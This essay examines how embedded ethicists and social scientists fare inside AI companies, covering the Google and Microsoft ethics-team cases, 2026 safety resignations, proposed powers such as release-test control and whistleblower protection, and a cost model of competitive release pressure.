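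Staff sometimes succeeded, especially if a team consulted them while still deciding what to build. Some avoided words such as "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. But success depended on who happened to be on the team. A director at one large company told the interviewer that there had never been a need to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

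Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not carried out. That figure includes any auditor who had even one recommendation ignored, so the share of recommendations ignored could be much lower.

Interviews like these may give too gloomy a picture. More than 150 people received an invitation, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people working on ethics in the industry and point out in *Owning Ethics* that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Ethics staff may therefore have stopped more releases than outsiders know about, although companies could publish a list of these if they wanted credit for them.

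### The Google and Microsoft teams

One well-known case shows how little protection these teams had. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google wanted its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her.

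Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had been looking for evidence that Gebru had suffered discrimination. The paper came out the next month. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru, who is Black, as proof of the risk people from marginalised groups take when they raise concerns.

Microsoft's ethics and society team worked more closely with products. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in 2022 and dismissed the last seven in March 2023. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The company kept a separate office that writes its responsible AI rules.

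Before the Microsoft team closed, it warned that a new image generator could hurt artists by copying their styles. Among other remedies, it suggested stopping users from entering the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting the team's remedies. The company said it had changed the tool in response to the concerns. If both accounts are right, the team influenced the design but didn't get the safeguards it wanted.

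Google's dispute was about what employees could publish, and competition with other companies played at most a minor role. At Microsoft, however, the hurry to release a new technology before competitors did was a stated reason for breaking up the team.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Ethics work has since become a more regular part of the industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies often found that developers had never tested a system for bias or had done so only after a scandal. Since 2023, more companies have created specialist jobs and standard procedures. Some teams now look for bias while they are still defining the problem, and some include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

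More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies still often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Jobs focused on users, design and policy are scarce and often insecure. Companies also tend to consult users only after settling a product's main features.

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so it is much better evidence of what staff say than of what their work changes. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The review covers fairness and privacy in many kinds of company, so it may not describe a frontier laboratory.

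The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and said publicly that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. Her resignation is a rare case of a social scientist leaving over how a company planned to make money from a model.

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first." Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of his criticism. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks wrote that companies carry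 on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon's resignation is evidence against relying on awareness alone, although Coxon was not a social scientist. By these accounts, Anthropic's staff were already very aware of the danger, yet the company was still developing more powerful models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, the same month it said it would slow down to overhaul its systems.

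Resigning may have had more effect than staying. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge in public attention after Coxon's post. Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace within days of it. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, so the resignation was at most one cause. Chee and colleagues call the departures of safety-minded scientists a "growing exodus" but give no numbers. Without them, we can't tell whether safety staff are leaving faster than other employees in an industry where people often change jobs.

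### The case against putting them on the team

Critics worry that social scientists who work for a company will adopt its way of thinking. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics staff tended to turn moral questions into checklists, software tools and business risks, because their coworkers understood those. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. This argument gives a company a reason to prevent harms that would embarrass it, but not profitable harms that nobody notices.

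*Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, written by embedded ethicists sympathetic to the practice, also warns that someone so close to a project may neglect more basic questions, such as whether large technology companies should have so much influence over health care. Outsiders can ask anything, but they often can't see the product until it is finished. Hubinger and Marks also show that employees can publicly criticise their company and keep their jobs, at least when they are senior researchers whom competitors would gladly hire.

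Managers may object that social scientists slow the team down. Fisher and Mahajan found that their conversations did not hamper the research, although one of the five German scientists dropped out because of time pressure. Ali and colleagues report that product teams often consulted ethics staff late, so everyone had to rush to fix problems just before a launch. One ethics worker thought that involving them much earlier would remove most of the teams' anger about delays. Earlier involvement would probably prevent some of those delays but not all of them, and a team can't make use of someone who finds serious problems if it never accepts a delay.

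Social scientists also disagree. An economist might approve a chatbot because it helps most patients, while an anthropologist objects that it fails those who can't afford regular meals. Managers could then follow whichever expert suits them. Engineers pose the same problem when they argue about safety margins, and companies still hire them. A team can reduce the problem by recording both opinions and the reason for its choice before it knows which option will be cheaper.

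The most serious objection is that an ethicist's presence can make a harmful product look respectable. Several people told Ali and colleagues about cases where the right answer was to do without AI rather than improve a model. An adviser whose job is to improve products may never get to say so. Google decided not to renew its Pentagon drone contract after staff protested against it in 2018. The protesters succeeded where ethics staff often fail, probably because the company could not easily replace so many engineers. Social scientists who want to stop a project may therefore need engineers' support more than a better argument.

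### Which powers would help

Most of these complaints stem from a lack of authority, so the table compares kinds of authority that might help. No experiment has compared them, so the table is based on the cases above and on how companies work.

| Power | What it could change | How a company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to the board | Executives can't keep a warning from the directors | Appoint directors who defer to executives |
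| Control of a release test | A product that fails stays unreleased | Choose an easy test or overrule the result |
| Right to publish | Customers and regulators learn of a danger | Withhold data or drag out the legal review |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report a danger without losing their jobs | Keep employees from learning enough to report |

Metcalf and colleagues found disagreement over whether companies' ethics staff should report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief executive or top lawyer. Reporting directly to the board would let them bypass executives who are paid to meet a launch date. OpenAI took a step towards this in 2024, when it gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns.

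But a board has limited power if the rest of the company disagrees. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had complained about his candour, not about a particular product, but the episode suggests that they would find it hard to overrule a popular chief executive on a release.

Social scientists would affect products most directly if they controlled a release test. The company would have to agree on the pass mark before anyone saw the results. For the health chatbot, the pass mark might be that at least 80 per cent of trial patients end up following good advice. In the earlier example only about 62 per cent did, so the company would have to improve the chatbot and test it again.

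When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80 or 85 per cent, and often there was no clear answer. Social science alone cannot determine the number, so someone has to choose it. Patients, doctors and the company could do so together. Executives who wanted to overrule a failed test could be required to give the board their reasons in writing.

The right to publish would have helped Gebru and Mitchell more than any other power on the list. A company has a fair interest in keeping trade secrets out of a paper, so it could have 30 days to ask for specific cuts, after which the researcher could publish. Competition makes it harder for companies to honor that right, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

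Whistleblower protection matters most when every other safeguard has failed. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues about quitting a job after realising that, if a product went wrong, the worker would have to blow the whistle without protection. California's frontier law now bans large developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The law defines this as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

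That definition leaves out much of what a social scientist would find. If a chatbot put thousands of people with diabetes in hospital one at a time, there would be no single incident, and an employee who reported it would probably have to rely on older employment laws. The EU's protection is broader in one way, because its whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, whether or not the danger is catastrophic.

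Control of a release test seems the most valuable of the four, because the others depend on somebody reacting to a warning. But it would need support from at least one of the others, because executives who can secretly overrule a test still control it.

None of these powers helps if colleagues think the work has nothing to do with them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organisation that wanted better templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). The researchers found that employees' resistance to such tools was a bigger problem than the tools' quality. The study covered one organisation, but it suggests a company should win over its engineers before it gives anyone a veto.

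### What an insider can do in a race

A social scientist is most useful for catching mistakes that the company would want to avoid if it knew about them. The hospital algorithm, for example, used cost as a stand-in for need, and correcting that would have made the product work better. Badly chosen raters and warnings that patients misread are similar mistakes. Competitors don't force a company to make them, though haste makes them more likely.

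Harm that the company knows about and finds profitable is much harder to prevent. Suppose the health chatbot has a flaw that will do $100 million of damage to the public, of which the company expects to bear $20 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Each week of delay costs it $10 million in sales. A three-week repair would cost $30 million, so the company releases the chatbot with the flaw. If a social scientist finds a repair that takes one week, it costs only $10 million, and the company makes it. The social scientist has then changed the product without any formal power, by lowering the cost of the repair.

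Now suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar chatbot, and each week of delay costs $25 million because customers who leave may not come back. Even the one-week repair costs more than the $20 million the company expects it to save, so the company ignores the social scientist's evidence, even though it is as good as before. An executive described this pressure to Metcalf and colleagues, saying that a company puts itself "at a disadvantage" by following rules nobody has really set.

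The methods also suit a slower industry. Fisher's conversations take 12 weeks, and public consultation can take longer. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, argues that such methods were not designed for speed, secrecy or rivalry between states. An OpenAI model drafted the report and the university's Andrew Maynard edited it, so it is weaker evidence than a field study, but the timing problem is real. If a company releases a new model every three months, a 12-week study of one model ends about when the next comes out. Staff could still apply the results to later models if the same problem persists.

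No member of a development team can control when a competitor launches, how much money investors expect or whether a government thinks it is losing to China. A social scientist can tell executives that a hurried release will hurt people, and can resign if they go ahead, but neither will stop the competitor from launching.

Law can make the insider's advice harder to ignore. Deng and colleagues found that staff often win money and time for responsible AI by pointing to existing or expected regulation, especially in companies with established legal departments. In the chatbot example, suppose a new liability law raises the company's own expected loss from $20 million to $80 million. The company would now make the three-week repair, even though it costs $75 million with the competitor about to launch. If the law held the competitor to the same standard, both companies would have to delay, and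 the cost of each week of delay would fall back towards $10 million.
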